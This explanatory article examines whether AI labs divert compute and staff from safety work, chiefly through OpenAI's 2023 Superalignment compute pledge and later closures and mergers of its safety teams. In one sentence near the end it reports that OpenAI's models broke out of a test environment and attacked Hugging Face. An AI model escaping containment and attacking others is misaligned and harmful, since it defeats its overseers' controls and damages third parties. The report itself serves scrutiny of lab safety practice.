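# Diversion of Compute and Staff Away from Safety Teams at AI Labs

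## What counts as diverting resources from safety

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, divide a limited supply of chips and researchers among serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety work. Safety work covers any research, testing or oversight that aims to keep models from causing harm, whichever team does it. A lab diverts resources from safety when it decides to move chips, people or other resources that safety work already had, or had been promised, to another use. Critics of the labs suspect managers and executives of doing this under commercial pressure. The suspicion is hard to check, partly because labs publish little about how they allocate resources, and partly because people use "diversion" for several different events, some of which involve no decision against safety.

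### What a lab has to divide

Most of the argument concerns compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. Labs use compute for inference, capability research and safety research. Inference is running a trained model, mostly to answer customers' questions or do paid work for them. Capability research involves training stronger models and looking for better ways to train them. Safety research includes testing, which may involve running a model thousands of times to find out when it misbehaves. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, expresses the conflict between these uses as an equation. If x, s and i are the shares of compute that go to capability research, safety research and inference, then x + s + i = 1, so an extra percentage point for safety research has to come from inference or capability research.

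OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference, after giving R&D a higher share in 2024, according to estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The R&D share includes both capability research and safety work, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much compute went to safety. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work, presumably including safety experiments.

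This matters mainly because a lab that runs short of chips can't buy more quickly, and buying them is expensive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, published in May 2026, reported that chip rental prices had risen by roughly 30 percent so far that year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects demand for compute to exceed the world's entire supply, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*.

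Anthropic, a rival lab, describes the same shortage in its S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before listing its shares. It runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", has more customer demand than it can serve, and does not disclose how it divides compute between workloads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It typically pays more per unit for extra capacity at short notice. In an earlier draft that Reuters reviewed, Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and did not disclose its safety spending, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

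Some of a lab's compute may be hard to move from one use to another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to the labs' models from their own data centres, and a lab may have no operational control over those chips, in which case it could not give them to researchers. Including or excluding them changes a lab's total by around 10 to 25 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic also warns in its S-1, as Gan notes, that it could end up with leased infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. An executive who leaves chips like these on customer work is therefore not necessarily denying compute to safety researchers.

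Compute is the easiest resource to put a number on, but safety work also depends on people, on access and on authority. A lab can move an experienced researcher as readily as it can move a chip, and a headcount will not register that it replaced her with a newcomer. Access means the chance to work with an unreleased model early enough for the results to matter, and sometimes to inspect its internals. Decision rights are powers such as approving requests for compute or holding up a launch. A testing team that keeps every member and every chip, but receives the model two days before release instead of two months, has lost something that no safety share would record. (A safety share is the fraction of some stated total, whether compute, staff or money, that goes to safety work.)

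### Dilution, non-delivery, diversion and relabelling

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and gives 50 to capability research, 45 to customers and 5 to safety work. Gan assumes this split as the starting point of a model and does not present it as a measurement of any real lab. A year later, the lab has 400 units and gives 8 to safety work. That growth is fast, but OpenAI grew at about this pace two years in a row. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.)

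**Dilution** occurs when safety's share of resources falls because everything else grows faster, with no cut to safety work. For example, if a lab's total compute grows from 100 units to 400 while its safety researchers' compute grows from 5 units to 8, the researchers have 60 percent more compute than before, but their share has dropped from 5 percent to 2 percent. The lab would have had to give them 20 units to keep their share at 5 percent.

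AI labs have diluted other uses of compute in this way, spending more on them while their share of the total fell. Anthropic spent $1.02 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2025 and $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, but Tom's Hardware estimates that serving fell from at most 44 percent of its compute spending to at most 27 percent. At OpenAI, the share spent on R&D fell instead. Epoch AI's figures show OpenAI's R&D compute spending rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion or so in 2025, while its total cloud spending rose from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion. R&D's share therefore fell from about 74 percent to 55 percent. Neither example concerns safety, and the OpenAI calculation compares a projection with a reported total.

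Whether dilution does harm depends on whether safety knowledge comes from the amount of compute or from its share, and the literature does not settle this. Gan's baseline assumes that the share matters. He gives the speed of safety learning, relative to its speed at a 5 percent share, as ½ + ½√(s/0.05), where s is the share. The first term is learning that happens without dedicated compute, and the second grows with the square root of the share. At a 2 percent share the result is about 0.82, so the invented lab would learn some 18 percent more slowly after its dilution. In a variant, Gan assumes that the absolute amount matters instead, and the lab then learns faster with 8 units than it did with 5. Gan chose the formula's numbers for a worked scenario, so the 18 percent is only illustrative.

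Suppose the chief executive had promised the safety team that it would always have 5 percent of the lab's compute. In the second year the lab owes the team 20 units but provides only 8. This is **non-delivery**, the failure to provide a promised resource. The allocation is the same as under dilution, but here it breaks a promise. The wording of the promise matters. If the chief executive had promised 5 percent of the compute the lab held in the first year, the lab would have owed only 5 units, and 8 would have exceeded the promise. OpenAI made this second kind of promise in 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date to its superintelligence safety effort. A shortfall may occur because the chips came late or the team was too small to use them. If an executive sent the missing 12 units to a training run instead, the non-delivery is also a diversion.

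The plainest form of **diversion** is taking away resources a safety team already has and using them for other work, which doesn't require breaking a promise about the future. Suppose a safety team is running experiments on its 8 units of compute. A product launch runs short of capacity, and a vice-president takes 3 of those units for the rest of the year. A lab can also divert staff, for example by moving ten people from testing models for dangerous behaviour to improving a coding product.

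But suppose the ten people move to the product division and go on testing for dangerous behaviour there, with the same chips and the same access. This reorganisation leaves the work intact, although "lab breaks up safety team" would be an accurate headline for both cases. To tell them apart, one has to know what the ten people were doing a month later. In a mixed case, which is probably harder to spot, the people and chips stay on the work but the head of the team loses the power to delay a launch.

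The last possibility is **relabelling**, in which a lab counts work as safety, or stops counting it, without changing what anyone does. The invented lab might announce that it now devotes 20 units to safety because it has started to include 12 units of existing work on making its models follow instructions more reliably. This would bring its reported share back to 5 percent. It could also drop the label from a project and appear to have cut its safety effort sharply. Relabelling is not necessarily dishonest because, as Gan points out, safety research is hard to tell from capability research, and legitimate safety research can advance capability.

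| Case | Total compute | Counted as safety | Safety share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 5 | 5% | Starting point |
| Dilution | 400 | 8 | 2% | Other uses grew faster |
| Non-delivery | 400 | 8 | 2% | The lab had promised 20 |
| Diversion | 400 | 5 | 1.25% | An executive took 3 of the team's 8 |
| Relabelling | 400 | 20 | 5% | 12 units of existing work changed category |

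### What it takes to show diversion by managers

To show that managers diverted resources from safety, one needs four things:

1. a baseline, which is what safety work had before or what someone had promised it;
2. a departure from that baseline;
3. an identifiable decision that caused the departure;
4. a reason to think the safety work was worth more than what replaced it.

A baseline share is usable only if it is clear which total it is a share of. The invented lab's 8 units are 2 percent of its 400 units of compute, but 4 percent of its R&D compute if R&D gets half the total. Comparing a share of one total with a share of the other can create a false fall or hide a real one. If OpenAI had kept safety work at a tenth of its R&D compute through 2024 and 2025 (a made-up figure), safety's share of total compute would still have fallen from 7.4 percent to 5.5 percent, because R&D's share shrank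 as inference's grew.

Diversion requires a decision, which excludes losses the lab didn't choose, such as when researchers resign, suppliers deliver late or projects end. Dilution is harder to classify, because someone did decide where the hypothetical lab's 300 new units would go and could have sent more of them to safety. It seems fair to hold executives responsible for that choice. But giving the safety team too little of the new supply is a different charge from taking away what it had, and it requires a separate argument about how much the team should have received.

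Worth is the hardest of the four to establish. Some safety experiments lead nowhere, and a manager who stops one and gives its chips to a better project has done the job well. Worth also depends on whose interests are considered. Owners who care mainly about revenue may be content for 3 units to go to a launch, in which case there is no agency problem (a conflict between what a manager wants and what the owners want), even if the public is worse off.

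A full answer would compare the risk of catastrophe that extra safety compute removes with the services that customers give up for it, as Gan does. In his scenario, customers give up 11.5 percent of their services for a well-timed programme that lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the starting probability is 25 percent, a programme with the same budget lowers it to 14 percent. The benefit is therefore 24 or 11 percentage points depending on the assumed starting probability, and Gan states that these inputs are judgments.

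A low safety share does not by itself show that a lab has diverted resources. A lab that reports 2 percent may have been at 1 percent the year before, and may never have promised more. The figure might also reflect a narrow definition of safety, or a programme that depends more on skilled people than on chips. Even a share that is plainly too small for the danger may have been too small since the lab opened, which would be a serious failing but not a diversion. A lab that reports 20 percent may still have diverted resources, for example by taking a third of that share away from the team that needed it most.

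The evidence meets the four requirements unevenly. Former employees can describe a promise and say who broke it, but they saw only part of the company and may have left on bad terms. News that a lab has dissolved a team shows that someone made a decision, but often not what happened to the team's work. Anthropic published the share of its resources that went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. If a lab published such figures repeatedly, using the same definitions, they could provide a baseline and show a departure from it. Outsiders would struggle to check the figures, because a cloud provider can see whether a customer is running training or inference, as Gan notes, but separating safety research from capability research is harder.

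Other evidence is less direct. Economic theories of managers' incentives and models of competition between labs give reasons to expect diversion or dilution, but do not show that either happened. Statistical studies of listed firms can test whether managers elsewhere move money as the theories predict. Accident investigators in other industries probably come closest to meeting all four requirements, because they can often obtain budgets, internal messages and testimony, and they know what the neglected work might have prevented. Their findings apply to AI labs only as far as the labs resemble the companies investigated.

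## Insider accounts of OpenAI's 20% compute pledge

The best documented case of insiders accusing a lab of depriving safety work of resources concerns OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute for research on controlling superintelligent AI. OpenAI published the promise, a leader of the team responsible for that research publicly complained about a shortage of compute, and about six people told a reporter that executives had refused the team's requests. These insiders agree that the team received far less than 20 percent, but their accounts don't establish exactly what OpenAI had committed to or where the compute went instead.

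### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, and gave it four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend). In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

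The size of this fixed amount depended on what counted as "secured" in July 2023, and readers disagreed about that. The word could cover only the chips already running, or also the capacity that OpenAI had contracted to receive over the following years, which would make the promise considerably larger.

OpenAI did not promise the compute to the Superalignment team alone. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute, from developing new methods to deploying them. But it also said the team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation. On a natural reading, compute for testing ChatGPT would not count towards the 20 percent.

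The biggest gap in the pledge's wording is the lack of a schedule. OpenAI might have meant that a fifth of its July 2023 compute would be available to the effort throughout the four years, or that it would provide a smaller total in instalments. The research plan gives some support to a late start. OpenAI wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. A team following this plan would need most of its compute near the end, once the system was built. It would still need a fair amount early on, because the plan also involved deliberately training misaligned models to check that the team's tests could detect them.

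### What people close to the team reported

OpenAI closed the team within a year. Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, Leike resigned a few days later, and OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them. The following week, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), in the magazine Fortune, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work.

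According to these people, OpenAI budgets compute among its researchers and reassesses the budget every quarter. Between budget meetings, a team can ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. The Superalignment team's regular allocation was far below the pledged amount, and executives also routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

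One source added that OpenAI had never given the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. This detail makes it harder to accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise, so the source probably did not invent it to hurt the company.

People on the team would know what they had asked for and what answer they got. They would be less likely to know what other teams had requested that quarter or exactly how much compute OpenAI had, which they would need to calculate a percentage. Kahn describes his sources only as familiar with the team's work, so some may not have been on it. All of them spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the equity of former employees who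 criticised it, although Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he had been unaware of this clause and that the company had never enforced it. Because the sources are anonymous, nobody outside Fortune can tell whether all six saw the refusals themselves or some heard about them from the others.

The sources disagreed about the timing of the compute shortage. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman with Sutskever's vote and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever never returned to work, and the sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start. A constant shortage would mean that OpenAI never delivered what it had promised, while a worsening one could mean that the team lost compute it already had.

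It is also unclear how much research the shortage prevented. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on experiments in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one. A source told Kahn that lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, but did not say what those were. Since OpenAI refused the team's requests for compute, the shortage can't be explained by a new team having no use for so many chips yet.

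Leike complained about compute under his own name. In posts quoted by Kahn, he wrote on X after resigning that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and that "Sometimes we were struggling for compute". He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In another post, which Fortune (2024) reported on the day he resigned, he said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. As co-leader, he was well placed to know what the team had asked for, and his timing fits the account of a shortage that worsened after November. But he did not mention the 20 percent pledge, give a figure or accuse a particular executive of refusing a request. The leaders of many teams at a lab short of chips could probably say that they sometimes struggle for compute.

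In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI. Tech Brew's summary of the article puts the Superalignment team's compute at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. The investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he cofounded Anthropic. Amodei cannot have witnessed the allocation, because he left OpenAI more than two years before the pledge. Sutskever could have known about it, at least until he stopped working there in November 2023. Tech Brew does not attribute the figure to anyone.

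Tech Brew also doesn't give the total that the percentage refers to. It could be OpenAI's compute in July 2023 or its compute at the time of each allocation, and those totals soon differed greatly. The detail about hardware matters because 2 percent of a company's chips is less than 2 percent of its processing capacity if those chips are its slowest. The New Yorker's figure is consistent with what Kahn's sources told him two years earlier, but it may not be independent of them, since the team had only about 25 people and the journalists may have interviewed the same former members.

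### How much compute 20 percent was

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, so it owed roughly 20,600 under its 20% pledge. Setting this much aside would have been a real sacrifice at first, but a quickly shrinking one as the fleet grew. By the end of 2025, the same amount was only 1.2 percent of OpenAI's estimated fleet.

| Reading of the pledge | H100-equivalents owed, end of 2025 | Share of fleet, end of 2023 | Share of fleet, end of 2024 | Share of fleet, end of 2025 |
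|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 fleet, throughout | 20,600 | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 fleet, each year | 5,150 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 20% of the current fleet | 348,600 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last row is for comparison, since OpenAI did not promise it in July 2023. Epoch AI estimates the 2025 fleet at 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, so the 1.2 percent figure could be between 0.9 and 1.6 percent. The share is slightly higher when measured by electrical power. OpenAI reported about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and a fifth of the earlier figure is 2.1 percent of the later one. The results differ because newer chips do more computing per watt.

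The starting total matters much more than these differences. OpenAI made the pledge in July 2023, when its fleet was presumably smaller than at the end of that year. If the fleet had been growing at its 2024 pace, it would have been about 54,000 H100-equivalents in July, and OpenAI would have owed 20 percent of that, or only 10,800. The pledge would be larger if it included chips on order. If "secured" covered everything OpenAI was running by the end of 2024, the pledge would come to 77,200 H100-equivalents, or 4.4 percent of the 2025 fleet.

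Whether 1 to 2 percent was a shortfall depends on when the compute was due and which total the pledge covered. When the team closed in May 2024, OpenAI would have had about 170,000 H100-equivalents if its fleet grew at a steady rate that year. If the full 20 percent was due from the beginning, the effort should by then have had about 12 percent of the fleet, or about 6 percent if the base was the smaller July 2023 total. A share of 1 to 2 percent is far short of both. But if OpenAI owed 5 percent a year, the effort should have had about 3 percent of the fleet, or 1.6 percent on the smaller base. The New Yorker's figure is therefore compatible with OpenAI being on schedule under the reading most favourable to the company, as is Kahn's finding that the team never got close to 20 percent.

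OpenAI also had a reason to deliver late. Suppose it gave the effort 1 percent of the 2023 fleet for three years and the remaining 17 percent in the fourth. That last instalment would be about 17,500 H100-equivalents, or only 1 percent of the fleet at the end of 2025. Waiting would have let OpenAI honour the pledge with a much smaller share of its compute, although the researchers would have spent most of the four years without the promised compute. The four years run until July 2027, so on this reading OpenAI could still keep its promise.

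### OpenAI's side

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's posts in May 2024. According to Kahn, they thanked him, wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and described an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. OpenAI also said it had folded the Superalignment researchers into its broader research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in this but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. In these responses, as Kahn and Holmes report them, OpenAI did not dispute that the team had lacked compute.

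In August 2024, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. He presented this as what the company had said in July 2023.

Altman could reasonably say that the compute was never meant for the Superalignment team alone, because OpenAI had said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But he changed the kind of work that counts. "Safety efforts" covers testing current models and preventing misuse, which OpenAI had described in 2023 as existing work separate from the new effort. If a company already spends 8 percent of its compute on such work, relabelling it would take the company 40 percent of the way to the new 20 percent target without giving any compute to research on superintelligence. It could get further by counting the automated filters that screen customers' conversations,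 which use more compute as the product gains users.

Altman also left out the words "secured to date", so his promise, taken literally, is much bigger. A fifth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would be almost 350,000 H100-equivalents, about 17 times the 20,600 that the 2023 wording would have required. Altman probably didn't mean to raise the commitment this much. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is meeting the commitment without knowing which work counts as safety.

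By 2026, Altman was speaking about safety in looser terms, telling the New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from wiping out or permanently disempowering humanity), a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The Decoder reports that Altman defended his changes of position by pointing out that the field moves extremely quickly. That is a reasonable argument for revising a research plan, but it is weaker for this pledge, which became easier to meet as the field grew.

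### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Several of the people involved have since testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's cofounders, who accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. The case went to trial in 2026, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The testimony described in press reports covers some of the same people and teams but includes no evidence on the compute pledge.

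Murati would have been the most useful witness, since Kahn's sources named her as one of the people behind the refusals. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), she said in a video deposition that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. If she is right, this is a reason to be careful with Altman's other assurances about safety, including the one from August 2024. Her testimony does not help establish how much compute the Superalignment team got.

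In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said of leaving OpenAI, "I had a big new vision", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. That vision became his new company, Safe Superintelligence. His answer doesn't support the claim that a lack of compute drove him out, but if Kahn's sources are right, he had stopped directing the team months before he left.

Compute came up when OpenAI's lawyers cross-examined Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on preparing for the risks of very capable AI. She agreed that commercial products needed a lot of computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She was speaking about compute in general and did not say how much any safety team received. Campbell had worked on a different team from Superalignment, and she said Superalignment ended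 in late 2024, about seven months after Kahn reported its end. Kahn's date is more likely to be right because he was writing within days of the event.

### Non-delivery or diversion

If the pledge meant that a fifth of the July 2023 compute would be available from the start, as most people probably understood it, there is a strong case that OpenAI did not keep it. OpenAI could answer that it pledged the compute to a problem rather than to one team, and that other teams were also working on that problem. But then it would have had to give those teams most of the 20 percent while turning down requests from the team it had called its chief research bet, which is hard to believe. A better defence is that OpenAI planned to deliver the compute later, though it is odd that executives never told the team if they had such a schedule in mind.

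The evidence of diversion is weaker. OpenAI chose to refuse flex compute, and Kahn's sources said which executives were involved, but refusing a team extra chips does not take away chips it already uses. The reported worsening after November 2023 might mean that OpenAI cut the team's quarterly budget. It might equally mean that the budget stayed the same while the experiments grew, or that the team's share fell because OpenAI's fleet was expanding so fast, which would be dilution.

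None of these accounts shows what OpenAI used the withheld chips for. If it used them for ChatGPT or to train a new model, executives diverted compute that they had promised to safety work. If it used them to test current models, as Altman and Brockman's stated priorities might suggest, it moved compute from one kind of safety work to another. That could still break the 2023 pledge, but the dispute would be about which safety research is worth doing. OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets from July 2023 to May 2024 would resolve most of this uncertainty if they list what each team used its chips for.

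## Reported changes to safety teams

Outsiders almost never see a lab's compute budget, but they do hear when the lab closes a safety team or loses a well-known safety researcher. Most reports of such changes concern OpenAI. Journalists have reported that it closed or restructured at least five safety-related teams between May 2024 and August 2026, starting with Superalignment. OpenAI denies closing the last of them.

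Asking the same questions about every case makes comparison easier. How many people did the change affect, and where did they go? Does anyone still do the work, and can they still delay a release? How did the company explain the change?

| Case | People | Where they went | The work afterwards | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AGI safety staff, 2024 | About 14 of 30 | Left one by one | Continued with about 16 people | Said it was proud of its safety record |
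| OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, October 2024 | Team size unknown | About half left OpenAI | Probably ended in part | Let members look for other jobs inside |
| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, February 2026 | Seven | Other OpenAI teams | Unclear | Made the team's leader chief futurist |
| OpenAI's safety teams, July 2026 | All safety teams | Same work, under a head of research and safety | Continued | Wanted safety closer to model development |
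| OpenAI's Preparedness team, July 2026 (disputed) | Unknown, apparently no job losses | Existing teams, by type of risk | Continued, divided by subject | Denies disbanding the team |
| Microsoft's ethics and society team, 2023 | About seven | Laid off | A separate policy office remained | Said it had added such staff elsewhere |
| Meta's Responsible AI team, 2023 | Unknown | Mostly generative AI products | Spread across teams | Said members would still support the work |
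| Anthropic's product engineers, August 2026 | About 150 | Security, reliability and privacy | Gained staff | Announced the move itself |

The table does not show who could delay a release before or after each change, because reporters seldom find this out.

### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, August 2024) reported a count by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April. He said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety there and that only about 16 were left. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can, and AGI safety is research on how to keep it from causing a catastrophe.

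Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months earlier, so he presumably relied on friends who still worked there, and he decided who counted as an AGI safety researcher. But Goldman names eight people who left besides Sutskever and Leike, the leaders of Superalignment. With Kokotajlo, that makes 11 of the roughly 14 departures he counted, so his number is probably about right. OpenAI's spokesperson didn't address the number, but told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate about AI risk.

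Kokotajlo did not claim that anyone had organised these resignations, which he described as "people sort of individually giving up". Resignations aren't diversion, but executives may bear some responsibility if they made the work unrewarding or left the posts empty. Kokotajlo thought they had made the work unrewarding. He said that people focused on AGI safety were increasingly marginalised, that researchers felt discouraged from publishing on AGI risk, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish.

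OpenAI also grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 by October 2024. On Kokotajlo's numbers, AGI safety staff fell from about 3.9 percent of the company to 0.9 percent. If nobody had left, growth alone would have lowered the share to 1.8 percent, so growth accounts for more of the fall than the departures do. The dates don't match exactly, and the safety staff count leaves out everyone working on the safety of OpenAI's existing models.

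Lawfare published an argument that the departures are evidence about OpenAI. According to this argument, someone at a leading lab who believes AI could be catastrophic is in one of the best positions to reduce the danger or raise the alarm, and would give up that position only if the lab had really abandoned its support for safety work. This is a good reason to take the resignations seriously, but it assumes that leaving means giving up the work. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder on Goldman's list, both went to Anthropic. A researcher might leave because a rival offers more compute or more congenial colleagues, even if OpenAI's support for safety work is only mediocre.

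Goldman points out that AGI safety researchers invented some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models, for example to stop them writing malware. On that evidence, OpenAI's loss of half its AGI safety staff would matter even to an executive who thinks AGI is decades away or that fears of AI threatening humanity are overhyped. Goldman notes that several prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, think these fears are overhyped.

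### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company, and OpenAI closed his team. According to The Mendocino Voice, the team had studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and was especially concerned that a few companies might come to control most of the world's AI capability. Brundage said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish, which fits Kokotajlo's complaint. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI.

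Rosie Campbell gave the best evidence about the rest of the team when she testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI let the members look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none where she could focus on the work she wanted to do. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026) reports that about half the team left rather than take another job at OpenAI.

Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, and she was unhappy about the closure. But she testified under oath and said things that did not help Musk, such as that his own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Her figure is also vague, because half of the team could mean three people or 15, depending on the team's size.

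AGI Readiness is probably the clearest case at OpenAI of safety work ending along with the team. If the company had wanted the same research to continue elsewhere, Campbell would probably have found a job doing it. Whether this was diversion depends on whether the remaining half of the team moved to product teams or to other safety teams, which the testimony in the press doesn't cover. The team worked mostly on policy and preparation for the future, so closing it would not have removed anyone who tested models before release.

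The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is weaker evidence of a shift away from safety research than the team's name suggests. OpenAI created the team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam and disbanded it in early 2026, moving its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's chief futurist. Platformer says OpenAI set up the team to promote the company's mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone, which sounds more like internal advocacy than research on controlling AI systems. Gizmodo, however, described the team as apparently a successor to Superalignment, which would make its closure the second time OpenAI had abandoned the same research.

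If Platformer is right, closing Mission Alignment moved seven people and probably reduced technical safety work very little. It may still have made objections to launches less likely, since people whose job is to remind colleagues of the mission might object when others stay quiet, although it isn't clear that anyone had to listen to them. Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026, about five months after taking his new title.

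### The merger of safety into research

In July 2026, OpenAI made Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, vice-president of research and safety and put its safety teams under her. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving the company. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams under him, became interim head of safety systems and reported to Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relied on a report in Wired.

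Nobody reported that the merger cut staff or compute, and the work was too central to disappear. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that Heidecke's teams had handled the alignment of released models and tests for dangerous capabilities. Stan adds that the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

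Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff. He wrote that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, which made it harder to coordinate safety work. In a statement to Wired, he said that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

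Chen's explanation is plausible, but the faster release schedule his memo describes could also weaken safety work, however the teams are organised. If a lab goes from releasing four models a year to one a month, its testers have a third as much time for each model unless it hires more of them or finds faster tests. Each model would then get much less scrutiny, even though the safety team stayed the same size. The memo, as PYMNTS quotes it, gives no staffing figures, so it's unclear whether OpenAI made up for the faster schedule.

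The effect on Heidecke's authority is also unclear. According to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, his successor, Jain, reports to Glaese, who is responsible for research as well as safety and who reports to Chen. If Jain wants to delay a model and Glaese wants to finish it, the disagreement may never go beyond the two of them. But Glaese has led alignment research herself, and she might equally win arguments that Heidecke could not. Gizmodo considered whether OpenAI was trimming safety procedures to release products faster and found no direct evidence that it was.

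### The disputed end of Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this streamlining ahead of its planned share listing, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The timing drew attention because OpenAI's models had recently broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

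OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety. OpenAI gave the same statement to ETV Bharat for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

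Despite the denial, both accounts describe a separate leader for each type of risk. They differ on whether these leaders and their staff still make up a team. OpenAI's statement is compatible with a Preparedness team that still meets, shares staff and writes one assessment of each model, with a leader for each subject. It is also compatible with a team that exists only as a label for people who now work in different departments.

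This matters because some risks involve more than one subject. A model that is very good at hacking is more worrying if it can also improve itself, since it might break into other companies' computers to get the chips it needs. Constantin argued that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain has one, since all the leaders report to her. But Jain also oversees the rest of OpenAI's safety work, so she may have less time for this than the head of a dedicated team would.

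The work could also have shrunk without anyone losing a job if OpenAI gave responsibility for biological risk to someone who already had a full-time role, since that person may spend only a day a week on it. Hours spent on the work would be a much better measure than job titles, but neither the Financial Times' account, as Constantin relays it, nor the denial includes them.

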